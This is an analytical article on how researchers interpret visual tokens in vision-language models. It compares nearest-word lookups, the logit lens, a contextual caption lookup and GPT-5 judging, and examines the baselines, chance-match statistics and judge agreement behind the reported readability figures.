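Krojer's team printed the readings of 20 patches drawn at random, four from each of five depths in the language model, to show that they had not picked flattering examples. They also drew one of ten models at random for each patch. The table gives all four patches from the input and two from layer 16. The last column describes the captions that the contextual lookup found for the same patch, which gives some idea of what the patch contains.

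| Model and layer | Three nearest vocabulary words | Captions found by the contextual lookup |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo with SigLIP, input | hairy, Skinny, flashy | Swirling grass, swirls on a plane, a frizzy cat's tail |
| OLMo with SigLIP, input | Vanessa, (unprintable), Wolf | Letters on a train, a sign |
| LLaMA3 with CLIP, input | planted, opies, avou | A vase on a table, a tablecloth, a cup on a table |
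| OLMo with SigLIP, input | (a Hindi token), 218, Education | Sun on water, a bicycle, a bathing suit |
| OLMo with CLIP, layer 16 | him, men, Boys | A balding man, diners, an older man on a bench |
| Qwen2 with CLIP, layer 16 | (translate…, ([…, .isRequired | A stone chimney, a building, the roof of a house |

The first reading is fairly good, since "hairy" fits a frizzy tail. "Him, men, Boys" is better, although by layer 16 the language model may have contributed to it. The Qwen2 reading consists of fragments of program code, as do most of the others from that model, with pieces such as "urlencoded" and "GetX". The fragment "(translate" also appeared at layer 8 for an unrelated patch in a Qwen2 model with a different encoder, so it may well be a hub. For the patch in the table, the contextual lookup returned words for buildings, so the visual token was probably meaningful even though its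 nearest vocabulary words were not.

The readings in between are harder to judge. Nobody would have predicted "Vanessa", "Wolf" or "Planted" from the picture, but a generous reader could connect each of them to it. The first two are names, so if the patch contains lettering, the reader could say that the model has detected a name. "Planted" might come from a plant in a vase. Readers see the word first and then look for a connection, and they can nearly always find one in a photograph. Krojer's team saw the same habit in the AI model they used as a judge. When they gave it whole sentences instead of single words, its reasoning tended to find links where there might be none.

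The patches were drawn at random, so cherry-picking is not a concern, but 20 patches spread over ten models and five depths are too few to estimate what share of patches are readable. If only the first of the four input readings counts as a fit, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 1% to 81%.

### How often a list would fit by luck

Suppose a word chosen at random has a probability p of seeming related to a picture. If the k words in a list are independent, the probability that at least one of them seems related is

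1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1, which is only a guess, this gives 27% for three words, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The words in a real list are often variants of one another, which lowers these figures. Words like "white", which fits some part of most photographs, raise them. So does accepting a match anywhere in the picture, as with ClipCap's ten words, rather than only in a single patch.

Choosing which examples to show makes them even less reliable as evidence. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image, so if one in a hundred had a striking reading by luck, each photograph would have about six, more than enough to fill a figure in a paper.

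A researcher could measure the effect of luck by mixing real lists with lists from other images and checking whether readers who don't know which are which rate the real ones higher. None of these inspections included such a test. Lester and colleagues came closest when they tried random vectors, but that comparison only shows that the words in a list resemble one another more than chance would suggest. To test whether the words suit the task, they would have had to compare the BoolQ prompts with prompts for another task.

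### Patches compared with other patches

*Process then Retrieve* describes a way to inspect visual tokens by comparing them with each other instead of with words. The researchers picked a patch by hand and found the five other patches with the highest cosine similarity to it, both before and after the projector. In PaliGemma-3B, they chose patches on a blueberry in a bowl of fruit and on a dog's eye, and the nearest patches after projection came from visually related regions. In the larger PaliGemma2-10B, a patch on a red ladybug had its nearest neighbours on matching ladybugs, not on the leaf or a white ladybug in the same picture, and this grouping remained after projection.

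Qwen2-VL-2B has no separate projector of this kind, so the researchers compared an early stage of its encoder with the final visual tokens and saw a larger change. At the early stage, a patch at the centre of a clock was closest to patches of plain background along the top edge of the image, and the patches closest to one on a stop sign were scattered all over the image. In the final visual tokens, the clock patch was closest to patches around the clock's hands, and the stop-sign patch was closest to patches on the white letters of "STOP".

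The paper presents the stop sign as a demonstration of alignment between vision and text. The test can't show that, because it never compares a patch with a word. Suppose someone rotated all the visual tokens in the same way, using a rotation matrix R. For any two patches v and w,

cos(Rv, Rw) = cos(v, w)

so every patch would keep exactly the same neighbouring patches. Its nearest words could change completely, since the embedding matrix would not have moved. Visual tokens can therefore form tidy groups of blueberries, eyes and letters while none of the groups lies anywhere near the right word.

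The inspection is still relevant to the lookup, because no lookup could give the patches of one blueberry a consistent word if they were scattered among those of the plate and the strawberries. In these examples they were not scattered. But ladybugs and stop signs stand out from their surroundings, and a patch of wall or floor would have been a harder test. Closeness in the image may also explain some of the similarity. In PaliGemma2-10B, the patches most similar to a strawberry and a blueberry before projection were the ones around them in the image.

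### An assumption that went untested for months

Published examples can also discourage people from looking for themselves. In an appendix on the project's history, Krojer and colleagues write that they began in December 2024 convinced that the lookup did not work on visual tokens. Results in several papers had suggested this. Benno Krojer, the first author, had also read that vectors from different modalities occupy separate narrow cones, and he concluded too early that this was true of images and words inside a language model. The team therefore looked for ways to relate the two, such as rotating the vectors or learning a mapping between them.

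Next the researchers suspected that real photographs were too messy, since one patch can show several things and one object can cover many patches. They made a toy dataset called Mosaic, in which the model receives an image made of colours and has to name them in order ("red blue red pink"). Each visual token had one obvious meaning, and the model had to produce the word for it, but colour words rarely appeared among the nearest neighbours. The lookup gave fewer interpretable words on Mosaic than the researchers later found on natural images. They report this without figures, but it counts against the idea that visual tokens are hard to read mainly because each one mixes several meanings.

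The team didn't build an interactive demo that showed the nearest words for ordinary photographs until around July 2025. By luck, the demo used OLMo with CLIP, and the readable words surprised them. If it had used Qwen2, they would probably have seen mostly code fragments and taken them as confirmation of what they already believed. They write that they should have tried this on several models from the first day.

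The demo convinced the researchers that the words were worth counting, but they then had to decide which words fit. They spent another three months developing an automatic judge for that.

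## Scoring the words against human labels and captions

An easier way to decide which words fit is to compare them with existing human annotations. For the COCO photographs, annotators marked objects, named each one from a list of 80 categories, and wrote five captions per image. They hadn't seen any lookup results, so the returned words couldn't influence their annotations the way they can influence a reader's judgement. But the annotators had no reason to mention everything in a patch, so a word they left out may still be correct.

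### Captions and a random baseline

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They chose a model whose image encoder, BEIT, was trained on images without any text, and whose language model, GPT-J, was trained on text alone and stayed frozen. Only the projector between them, a single linear layer, was trained on images and captions together. The model still wrote captions about as good as those of a version with CLIP as its encoder.

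The team took 1,000 random COCO photographs, each of which gives 196 visual tokens in this model, and looked up the five vocabulary words or word pieces nearest to each token. They did the same for 1,000 random vectors, then scored all the lists with CLIPScore and BERTScore. CLIPScore compares CLIP's vector for a text with its vector for the image. BERTScore compares a text with the human captions by matching each word in one with the most similar word in the other, so "puppy" gets some credit where the caption has "dog".

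| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Words nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.3286 |
| Words nearest to visual tokens | 19.17 | 0.3291 |
| Five nouns from the human captions | 27.89 | 0.4470 |
| The model's own captions | 23.62 | 0.5251 |

The words nearest to the visual tokens fitted the images no better than words nearest to random vectors by either measure. The cumulative distributions of the two sets of CLIPScores were never more than 3.7 percentage points apart, and a gap that large often arises by chance with 1,000 images.

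The word lists score poorly, and they also look unrelated to the image. *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) gives the nearest words for 35 random patches from a photograph of a snowboarder on a slope. One patch lay nearest to "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". A random vector lay nearest to "Forestry", "Mage", "Hatch", "Buddh" and "Beaut". The lists for patches and for random vectors both averaged a BERTScore of 0.33, and the best list in each set scored 0.37.

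A few good readings might barely change an average over all patches. If 2% of the patches had lists as good as the human nouns and the rest were no better than random, the mean CLIPScore would rise by only 0.02 × (27.89 − 19.22) ≈ 0.17. Four such patches per image would raise the highest score in each image much more, but Schwettmann's team reports that the maximum scores were indistinguishable too.

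The choice of baseline may matter more. In the snowboarding photograph, the token "+++" appears in six of the 35 real lists and in none of the random ones, so the visual tokens were not like random vectors. They seem to share some component that has little to do with snowboarding, like the shared part of ClipCap's prefixes. Irrelevant entries like "+++" could lower the real scores and hide a small advantage. Also scoring each list against another image's captions would have avoided this problem, because the same entries would lower both scores.

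Schwettmann and colleagues did use mismatched images as a baseline in another part of the study, where they read words from single neurons in GPT-J's feed-forward layers. They selected the neurons with the largest estimated influence on the caption's first noun and kept those whose top tokens were mostly English words. The words from these neurons had a CLIPScore of 23.43 with the right image and 21.74 with a random one, so the score can detect fitting words when there are some. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28, and the team concludes that the translation from image to language happens inside the language model.

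The result for the input is strong evidence about this model, but the team studied only one model and chose it because its parts had been trained separately. LLaVA's encoder learned from captions before being attached to a language model, so its visual tokens could well lie closer to words that fit the image.

### How many tokens return the right label

Fan and colleagues tested the lookup on such models with a stricter criterion, counting a reading as correct only if the COCO label itself was among the five nearest words. They compared the lookup with the logit lens in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, in InternVL3 and in Qwen2.5-VL. In the shallow and middle layers of these models, the lookup found the right label more often.

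This supports using the embedding matrix for early layers, but it only compares two methods, and both could be poor. A separate analysis gives a better idea of how often the lookup works. Fan's team took all the visual tokens inside the box that annotators had drawn around an object and counted how many times the lookup returned the object's label. The share was about 2% at the input, rose quickly through the first layers, and settled at around 10% after layer 7. Among all visual tokens in the image, including those outside the boxes, the share with any correct label stayed below 7%.

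So if the dog's box covers 100 patches, the lookup returns "dog" for about two of them before the language model processes them. Contrary to what Neo and colleagues assumed, the projector places some visual tokens near the right word, but for most tokens on an object, the lookup doesn't return the object's name.

The 2% is somewhat unfair to the lookup, for two reasons. A box is a rectangle, so it also contains patches of lawn between the dog's legs. Fan and colleagues also estimate that about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens carry nothing specific to the image. Some of these lie nearest to "igh" and others to "jav", whatever the photograph shows. If the object filled half of its box, and if these uninformative tokens were as common on objects as elsewhere, the rate among the remaining tokens would be 2% / (0.5 × 0.6), or about 7%. That is still low. (The team did not find the same repetitive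 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, so the second correction wouldn't carry over to them.)

The 2% could also overstate how often the lookup detects the labeled object, because some words may appear in many lists regardless of the image. If "person" were such a hub and appeared in the lists of 2% of all visual tokens, about 2% of the tokens in every person's box would return the correct label, although the lookup had detected nobody. This could happen even though 2% is more than a hundred times the rate for random words, since five words picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would include a particular label only 0.016% of the time. Scoring the same lists against the labels of another photograph, and seeing how far the rate falls, would test for this. Fan's team doesn't report such a test.

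The rise to 10% by layer 7 seems to conflict with the finding that visual tokens barely change in the early layers. The two are compatible because the cosines start so low. Take a visual token whose cosine with "dog" is 0.1. If the early layers turn it until its cosine with its own starting vector is 0.8, its cosine with "dog" can be anything up to 0.68:

cos(arccos 0.1 − arccos 0.8) ≈ cos(84.3° − 36.9°) ≈ 0.68

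A modest change in a vector's direction is enough to bring a label into its five nearest words. The language model may produce the extra hits, so only the 2% measures what the encoder and projector supply.

### One hit per image or a rate per token

Fan and colleagues describe their comparison with the logit lens in two ways that don't agree. In the text, they check whether a label appears among the five words of *any* visual token in the image. Their formula for the score at layer ℓ instead averages over the visual tokens:

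A(ℓ) = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[tⱼ* is among the five words nearest to hⱼ]

Here hⱼ is the vector of visual token j at that layer, tⱼ* is the correct label, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single "dog" anywhere in the picture is a complete success under the first definition but counts as one token out of many under the second.

It is unclear from the paper which of the two definitions its comparison graph uses. The caption refers to both "matching accuracy", the name that goes with the formula, and "semantic recall", which would suit a count of the labels found. The later analysis of object boxes clearly counts tokens, as does a related graph in the supplement, where Fan and colleagues plot both the number and the share of tokens with a correct label. The two methods may rank the same under both definitions, but a score from the comparison graph is hard to interpret without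 knowing what it is a percentage of.

The two definitions can give very different numbers for the same output. The earlier formula for lists that match by chance applies here, with visual tokens in place of words. If each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens independently has a probability q of returning the label, the probability of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁷⁶. Five random words per token give q = 5/32,000.

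| Hit rate per token | Images with at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 0.016% (random words) | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| 1% | 99.7% |

A method that fails on 99% of the tokens would therefore find the label in nearly every image. Random words would find it in one image out of eleven or twelve, and would find at least one label more often in photographs with several labelled objects. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens instead of 32,000, random words would succeed in only about 2% of images, so the same any-token score would be more impressive in a model with a larger vocabulary.

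Neighbouring patches tend to show the same thing, so visual tokens are not independent, and this lowers the any-token score. Suppose 10% of the tokens return the label in one photograph out of ten, and none do in the other nine. The average rate per token is still 1%, but the label turns up in only 10% of the images, instead of the 99.7% expected if tokens were independent. Real data must lie somewhere between these extremes, and the average alone is not enough to work out where.

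The any-token definition also ignores location. A patch of sky that returned "dog" would count as a success if there was a dog anywhere in the photograph. That may be right for testing whether the visual tokens as a whole contain the word, because the encoder mixes information between patches. But using the words to locate objects in the image requires the rate inside the object. At 2% per token, assuming independence, an object that covers ten patches would have only an 18% chance of at least one correct reading, while one that covers a hundred would have an 87% chance.

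### The logit lens in late layers

Neo and colleagues also counted correct labels per token, but with the logit lens. They used COCO photographs with fairly large objects, between 20,000 and 30,000 square pixels, and checked whether the highest-scoring word at each patch of the object was the object's class. For each image, they then found the layer with the most correct patches.

| Model and method | What counts as correct | Counted over | Share |
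|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, lookup at the input (Fan and colleagues) | Label among five words | Tokens in the object's box | about 2% |
| The same after layer 7 (Fan and colleagues) | Label among five words | Tokens in the object's box | about 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5, logit lens at the best layer (Neo and colleagues) | Top word is the label | Tokens on the object, 170 images | 23.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, logit lens at the best layer (Neo and colleagues) | Top word is the label | Visual tokens, 253 images | 6.5% |

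This table doesn't show that the logit lens reads LLaVA-1.5 better than the lookup does. Neo's criterion is stricter, because only one word counts instead of five. But choosing the best of 33 layers separately for each image raises the score, since some layers will do well on a given image by luck. The objects were also large, and counting only patches on the object excludes most of the background that a box includes.

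The biggest difference is depth. The best layer was on average layer 25.7 of 33 in LLaVA-1.5 and 25.1 of 29 in Qwen2-VL-2B. By then the language model may have supplied the word itself. Neo and colleagues found a possible case of this in a photograph of a bunch of apples, where the logit lens returned numbers at background patches, perhaps a count of the apples. When they replaced those visual tokens with an average one, the logit lens still returned the numbers and the model's description of the image didn't change. The numbers probably came from the language model's own processing, not from those patches.

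The logit lens found almost no correct labels in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, but it found a few in Qwen2-VL-2B from the start. The LLaVA result agrees with Fan's finding that the lookup does better than the logit lens in those layers. A near-zero logit lens score is therefore poor evidence that early visual tokens have no readable content.

### From the word to the region

The lookup starts from a patch and ranks words. Jiang and colleagues went in the opposite direction, starting from a word and ranking patches. Their score answers a slightly different question, namely whether the vector for "dog" is closer to the patches that show the dog than to the rest of the image. It works as follows:

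1. Average the embedding-matrix rows of an object's label, as in the patch loss.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and every visual token in the image.
3. Select the patches whose cosine exceeds a threshold, which adapts to the case at hand.
4. Divide the area that the selected region shares with the object's true region by the total area the two cover together.
5. Average the result over all objects.

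The fourth step gives the intersection over union, a standard measure that ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The reference regions are masks that follow the outline of an object. Jiang's team calls them ground truth but doesn't say who drew them.

| Projector | Overlap with the reference mask |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.065 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after caption training | 0.142 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after instruction tuning | 0.152 |

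Suppose the dog covers 100 patches and the method also selects 100. If 25 patches belong to both regions, the union contains 175, and the overlap is 25/175 ≈ 0.143. This is about the score after caption training, so the method finds about a quarter of the object, and about three-quarters of the patches it selects are wrong. Under the same assumption, the method finds about 12 of the 100 patches with the random projector. Caption training roughly doubles that number, and instruction tuning, which also trains the language model, adds little.

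Jiang and colleagues don't compare these scores with the simpler method of selecting the entire image. The intersection would then be the object and the union would be the whole image, so the overlap would equal the object's share of the area. For an object that fills 15% of the photograph, that gives 0.15, as good as LLaVA-1.5. The random projector is a fairer baseline if it selects regions about as large as the trained one does, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. It is also unclear which images the scores describe, because the paper attributes 0.065 and 0.142 to a dataset called GranDf in one place and to 100 COCO photographs in another.

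With those reservations, the improvement over random weights suggests that caption training puts some information about objects into the directions of the visual tokens. There is still room for a better projector, and the one Jiang's team trained with the extra patch loss scored higher.

A model can do well on this test and badly on the lookup, or the reverse, because hubs affect them differently. In the earlier example, a meaningless fragment outranked the right word for both the dog patch and the car patch. Ranking the patches by their closeness to "dog" would still put the right one first, because the fragment isn't part of that comparison. But a visual token close to every word would harm this test more than the lookup, because it would be included in the region for every word.

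Jiang's score also depends on being given the right label. It measures whether a user who already knows there is a dog could find it. Someone who doesn't know what the model received needs the lookup to supply the word, which is harder.

### Right words that score zero

Exact label matching also rejects many readings that most people would accept. Take six patches from the photograph of the dog on the lawn, with invented but plausible readings:

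| Patch | Nearest words | Contains "dog"? | Fits the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | dog, dogs, puppy | Yes | Yes |
| Head | puppy, pup, hound | No | Yes |
| Ear | ear, ears, Ear | No | Yes |
| Collar | red, Red, crimson | No | Yes |
| Grass inside the dog's box | grass, lawn, grassy | No | Yes |
| Lawn further away | igh, jav, +++ | No | No |

The same visual tokens from the same model get four different scores, depending on the scoring rule. The label rate is 20% for the five tokens inside the box and 17% for all six. The score is 100% if one match anywhere is enough, and 83% if any fitting word counts.

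Synonyms and narrower terms are the easiest part to repair. COCO uses "person" for everyone, so "man", "woman" and "skier" all score zero unless the researcher adds them to the list of accepted words. But longer lists also make lucky hits more likely. With 20 accepted words per label, random words would produce at least one match in

1 − (1 − 100/32,000)⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 84%

of images, instead of 9%. The rate per token would rise too, but only from 0.016% to 0.31%. Anyone who accepts synonyms should therefore count tokens rather than images.

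Labels that don't correspond to a single token are harder to score. "Fire hydrant" and "dining table" are COCO categories, but no single word in a list can match them exactly. Fan and colleagues don't explain how they handled such labels. A tokenizer may also split an ordinary word into fragments. Neo and colleagues show logit lens readings such as "swe" on a sweater, "diam" on its diamond pattern and "gaz" on a child's face, presumably from "gaze". People can guess the full words, but a program that accepts any beginning of a word would also accept "swe" for "sweet".

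Jiang's method of averaging the pieces avoids the guessing but puts long or unusual names at a disadvantage regardless of the image, because they split into more pieces. If a label consists of two tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so a visual token that matched the first piece perfectly would score only 0.71 against the whole label. With three such pieces, it would score 0.58.

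Patches without a labelled object can't score, whatever their words. COCO's 80 categories include dogs and cars but not grass, sky or walls, which cover most of the area in many photographs. If a dog is the only labelled object in a photograph and its box holds 100 of the 576 visual tokens, at most 17% of the tokens can match a label, even if all of them are read correctly. This is one reason why Fan's figure of less than 7% for all visual tokens doesn't mean that the rest are meaningless.

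Colours, parts and details are the hardest to score, because annotators weren't asked to label them and a correct word may have no label to match. Jiang and colleagues note that a television may be labelled only "TV", with no mention of its colour. If a patch can hold several meanings, a label covers one of them, and words for the others may fill the five places in the list. Neo and colleagues also found Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" among the words for a photograph of a switch. An English label wouldn't match those words even if they described the patch exactly.

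Captions are easier to match than labels, since they mention colours and surroundings and BERTScore gives credit for related words. But random word lists score 0.33 on BERTScore, and five nouns taken from human captions score only 0.45. With a gap this small, a few fitting words among hundreds would be hard to detect.

Many words can therefore fit even when the score against labels is low, and the gap can be large. Krojer and colleagues count a visual token as readable if a judge finds any of its words related to the image. Using the lookup, they found that about 30% of visual tokens were readable on average across their models and layers.

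## Scoring the words by human judgement

That figure comes from a large attempt to count every reading a person might accept, whether or not it matches a label. For the nine models they trained themselves, Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to score 24,300 lists of five words. They compared its scores with their own on a sample.

### One word out of five

The researchers drew 100 patches from 100 images in PixMo-Cap, a collection of images with long, detailed captions. They read every patch in all nine models, at nine depths, with the nearest-word lookup, the logit lens and the contextual lookup. For each reading, GPT-5 received the whole image with a red box around the region, a close-up of the box and the five words. It could accept a word for any of three reasons:

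- **Concrete:** the word names something visible in the box, such as an object, a colour, a texture or printed text.
- **Abstract:** the word describes a mood, activity or idea connected with what the box shows.
- **Global:** the word names something visible elsewhere in the image but not in the box.

A token counts as readable if at least one of its words is accepted. For a patch on the ear of the dog on the lawn, "ear" would be concrete and "friendly" would be abstract. "Grass" would be global if the box contained no lawn. A list with "grass" and four fragments of program code would therefore count as readable, just like a list with "ear", "fur" and "puppy".

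The box is also larger than the token, because it includes the eight surrounding patches. This is reasonable because a single patch is often too small to recognise, but a word that fits only a neighbouring patch still counts as concrete.

The three methods were not compared on quite equal terms. The judge saw only single words from the contextual lookup, not the captions they came from, which Krojer's team considered the fairest arrangement. But the contextual lookup can use the caption to complete a word fragment. If "belfry" is split into "b", "elf" and "ry" and the lookup matches "elf", the judge sees "belfry". The other two methods return only the fragment, so the judge would see "elf" when assessing a church tower.

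With 100 patches, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for any one model and layer. Averaging over many models and layers reduces the error, but if the same patches are reused, it does so by less than if each word list came from a different patch.

### Checking the judge against the authors

To check GPT-5's verdicts, the authors themselves scored 1,020 instances (360 from the nearest-word lookup, 360 from the logit lens and 300 from the contextual lookup). Each instance consisted of a patch and the five words from one method. An average of 1.8 authors scored each instance, and a token counted as readable if a majority of those who scored it accepted at least one word. GPT-5's verdict matched theirs in 84.4% of cases.

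Raw agreement can be misleading. If only 10% of the lists were readable, a judge that rejected everything would agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is what two raters would reach if each kept their own proportion of "readable" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, so the judge that rejects everything gets 0.

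Krojer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68. Together with the 84.4%, this implies an expected agreement of about 51%:

(0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.68

GPT-5 disagreed on 15.6% of the instances, or about 159, compared with the 49% expected from random verdicts. That is good agreement for such a loosely defined question, but three things limit what it proves.

The 1,020 instances mix three methods with very different success rates. Suppose a program accepted every list from the contextual lookup and rejected all the others, without looking at the images. If the sample had each method's average readability, the program would agree with the authors about 71% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.36. Some of the combined kappa of 0.68 may therefore come from telling whole words from code fragments, which is easy. Separate kappas for the three methods would show whether it does, but the paper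 doesn't report them.

Kappa also doesn't show which way the judge errs. If GPT-5 were too generous in all 159 disagreements, it would overstate readability in the sample by 15.6 percentage points. If it were equally likely to err on readable and unreadable lists, it would overstate low scores and understate high ones, because a method with few readable lists gives it more chances to accept an unreadable one. On that assumption, the averages for all 15 models would change as follows.

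| Method | Share GPT-5 calls readable | Share the authors would call readable |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-word lookup | 32% | 24% |
| Logit lens | 24% | 12% |
| Contextual lookup | 68% | 76% |

The ranking would survive, and the contextual lookup's lead would grow.

The third limit is that the annotators were the authors. They had refined the judge's prompt over several versions, and their annotation form used the same three relations. The agreement shows that GPT-5 applies their standard, but not that other people would judge the words the same way. The authors also knew what they hoped to find, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which method had produced a list. Whole words would often have revealed that a list came from the contextual lookup. If that made the authors more generous towards it, their verdicts would be biased, and comparing GPT-5 with them could not reveal the bias.

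It is harder to guess which way such a bias would go for the nearest-word lookup. The team first planned to report that the lookup works better than people assume, but the published paper argues that it underestimates how readable visual tokens are.

The paper also doesn't report how often the authors agreed with one another. Instances had 1.8 annotators on average, so many had at least two, and the data should exist. GPT-5 is as good as a person at this task if two authors agree with a kappa of only about 0.7, but clearly worse if they reach 0.9.

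### Readability by model

An early version of the study by Krojer and colleagues covered ten models. Reviewers asked for more, so the final version covers 15. The team trained nine of them with frozen language models, and other developers had released the other six.

| Models | Nearest-word lookup | Contextual lookup |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with three encoders | 34–62% | mostly 60–85% |
| Llama 3 8B with three encoders | 20–50% | mostly 60–85% |
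| Qwen2-7B with three encoders | below 20% | mostly 60–85% |
| Molmo-72B | 70% on average | 78% on average |
| Molmo-7B-D | typically 11–35% on average | 86% on average |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | typically 11–35% on average | 55–62% on average |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | typically 11–35% on average | 33–35% on average |
| All 15 models | 32% | 68% |

The figures for the trained models are ranges over layers and encoders. The figures for the contextual lookup were computed before the hub correction, which would raise the lowest of them considerably.

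The 32% is an average over very different models and would change if other models were chosen. The lookup works about half the time on OLMo, but so rarely on Qwen2 that someone who tried it only there would probably give up on it.

It isn't clear why the families differ so much. Their order matches the size of their vocabularies (roughly 50,000 tokens for OLMo, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 152,000 for Qwen2). A larger vocabulary contains more code fragments and rare word pieces that can push a fitting word out of the top five. But LLaVA-1.5 has only 32,000 tokens and doesn't do especially well, so size can't be the whole explanation, and hubs may also contribute.

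Molmo-72B is the exception, with a score of 70%. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Molmo, appears to have built it on Qwen2-72B, so Krojer's team seem mistaken in suggesting that it scores 70% because it is built on OLMo. If so, the same family gives both the worst and the best results for the nearest-word lookup, and a low score depends on the model's size or training as well as its family. The Molmo developers trained the language model along with the projector, whereas Krojer's team kept theirs frozen.

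The logit lens averages 24%, but its score depends heavily on the layer. It stays below 25% in the early layers of the nine trained models and reaches 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of the OLMo models.

The team also tried to improve on the logit lens with a tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. They trained the corrections on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images. Average readability rose from 7.1% to 8.9% for Llama 3 with SigLIP, but it fell for the other three combinations they tested, including from 34.3% to 25.2% for OLMo with CLIP. This may be because a tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final prediction of the next token, which need not describe the patch.

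### The captions behind the contextual lookup

The contextual lookup's reference vectors come from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described regions of photographs in short phrases, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". Krojer and colleagues removed duplicates, leaving 2,991,848 phrases, and ran these through each language model. At each of the eight layers, they kept at most 20 vectors per vocabulary token, chosen so that every occurrence of the token was equally likely to be kept.

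The limit of 20 prevents "white" from taking up thousands of places. The finished collection covers 26,862 different tokens.

Besides adding context, this selection probably excludes the fragments of program code that fill the Qwen2 readings, such as "(translate", because people wrote the phrases to describe pictures. Part of the gap between 32% and 68% may come from leaving them out rather than from better reference vectors. Restricting the nearest-word lookup to the same 26,862 tokens would separate the two effects. The paper doesn't include that comparison, although it would need no new vectors.

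Reviewers asked how much the results depend on the choice of captions. In response, the team tested how the number of stored vectors affects the results by keeping only a random subset of them for three models.

| Share of the collection | Readable visual tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

At 0.1%, the collection can hold at most about 540 vectors per layer, or 4,300 in total. The team infers that a smaller collection makes descriptions less precise but rarely makes a readable token unreadable. That is plausible, since "building" may be an acceptable description when "belfry" is missing. But a lenient judge would produce the same pattern. If a few thousand randomly chosen vectors are enough to find an acceptable word for 58% of patches, the acceptable words can't be very specific.

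The test varies the number of captions but not their subject matter. The team expects worse readings for specialised scientific images and for cultural settings that Visual Genome covers poorly. Nouns make up 45–50% of the words returned, and the team warns that this may reflect the captions rather than the visual tokens, because people describing regions of a photograph mostly name things. The team has also released a more general collection but reports no readability scores for it.

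A smaller experiment shows how much the stored captions can affect the top answer. For 20 readable visual tokens, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rewrote the best-matching phrases over six rounds, and the team kept the phrases closest to the visual token. The cosine rose for 17 of the tokens, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.017. For seven tokens, the top word changed. One patch had matched "beef" in "the sign reads dried beef king", but "meats" in "the placard shows assorted meats" came closer. The lookup had not ranked "meats" first because none of the stored contexts for that word matched the patch as closely.

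The captions also give a reader context that the judge never saw. Krojer's team took 50 top results that GPT-5 had accepted and compared each word with the words before it in the caption. The context helped in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%.

### How lenient is the judge?

The prompt gives GPT-5 broad criteria. Besides moods and activities, the abstract relation covers "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". The prompt explicitly allows qualities such as "beautiful" and "modern", which fit a large share of all photographs.

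In the contextual lookup's results for ten of the models, 65% of the accepted interpretations were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global. The most frequent abstract word was "foreground", which nearly every photograph has. It appeared 153 times, followed by "background" and "backdrop". The most frequent concrete words were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", which may be correct but give little information about what the patch shows.

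Accepting global words is easier to defend than accepting "foreground", because the encoder mixes information between patches, but it lets a patch's word match anything in the image. If each readable token had only one kind of accepted word, excluding the global ones would lower the contextual lookup's 68% to about 57%, and accepting only concrete words would lower it to 44%. These are rough estimates, because many tokens have several accepted words. Krojer and colleagues don't report the split for the nearest-word lookup.

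A method's score when there is little to read is a better test of leniency. After only 100 training steps, the projector between CLIP and OLMo-7B had learned hardly anything, yet the judge rated about 12% of its visual tokens readable under the contextual lookup. The team describes this as nearly random. If each of a token's five words independently had only a 2.5% chance of being accepted, about 12% of tokens would have at least one accepted word, so even a fairly strict judge would rate some tokens readable by chance.

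If 12% is the rate at which meaningless tokens pass, the share s that really is meaningful follows from

observed share = s + (1 − s) × 0.12

For the contextual lookup, an observed 68% gives s ≈ 64%. Applying the same rate to the nearest-word lookup lowers the observed 32% to about 23%. But nobody has measured the rate for that lookup, and it probably differs between models. It may be close to zero in Qwen2, where most of the returned words are code, and higher in OLMo, which returns more ordinary words.

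The 12% may also be too low. In another experiment by the same team, a model was trained only to answer "top" or "bottom", yet about 38% of its tokens still counted as readable. The accepted words were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these may be real readings, since the task is about position, but the result also suggests that a projector can score far above 12% with a few generic words.

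The missing control matters most for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. Krojer's team found that DINOv2's visual tokens were about as readable as those of CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions, with all three methods. Schwettmann's team also used an encoder trained without text, but found that the nearest words fitted the images no better than words nearest to random vectors. The two studies used different encoders, projectors and language models, so both results may be right. But Krojer's study didn't include random vectors, so it is hard to tell how much of DINOv2's score comes from a lenient judge.

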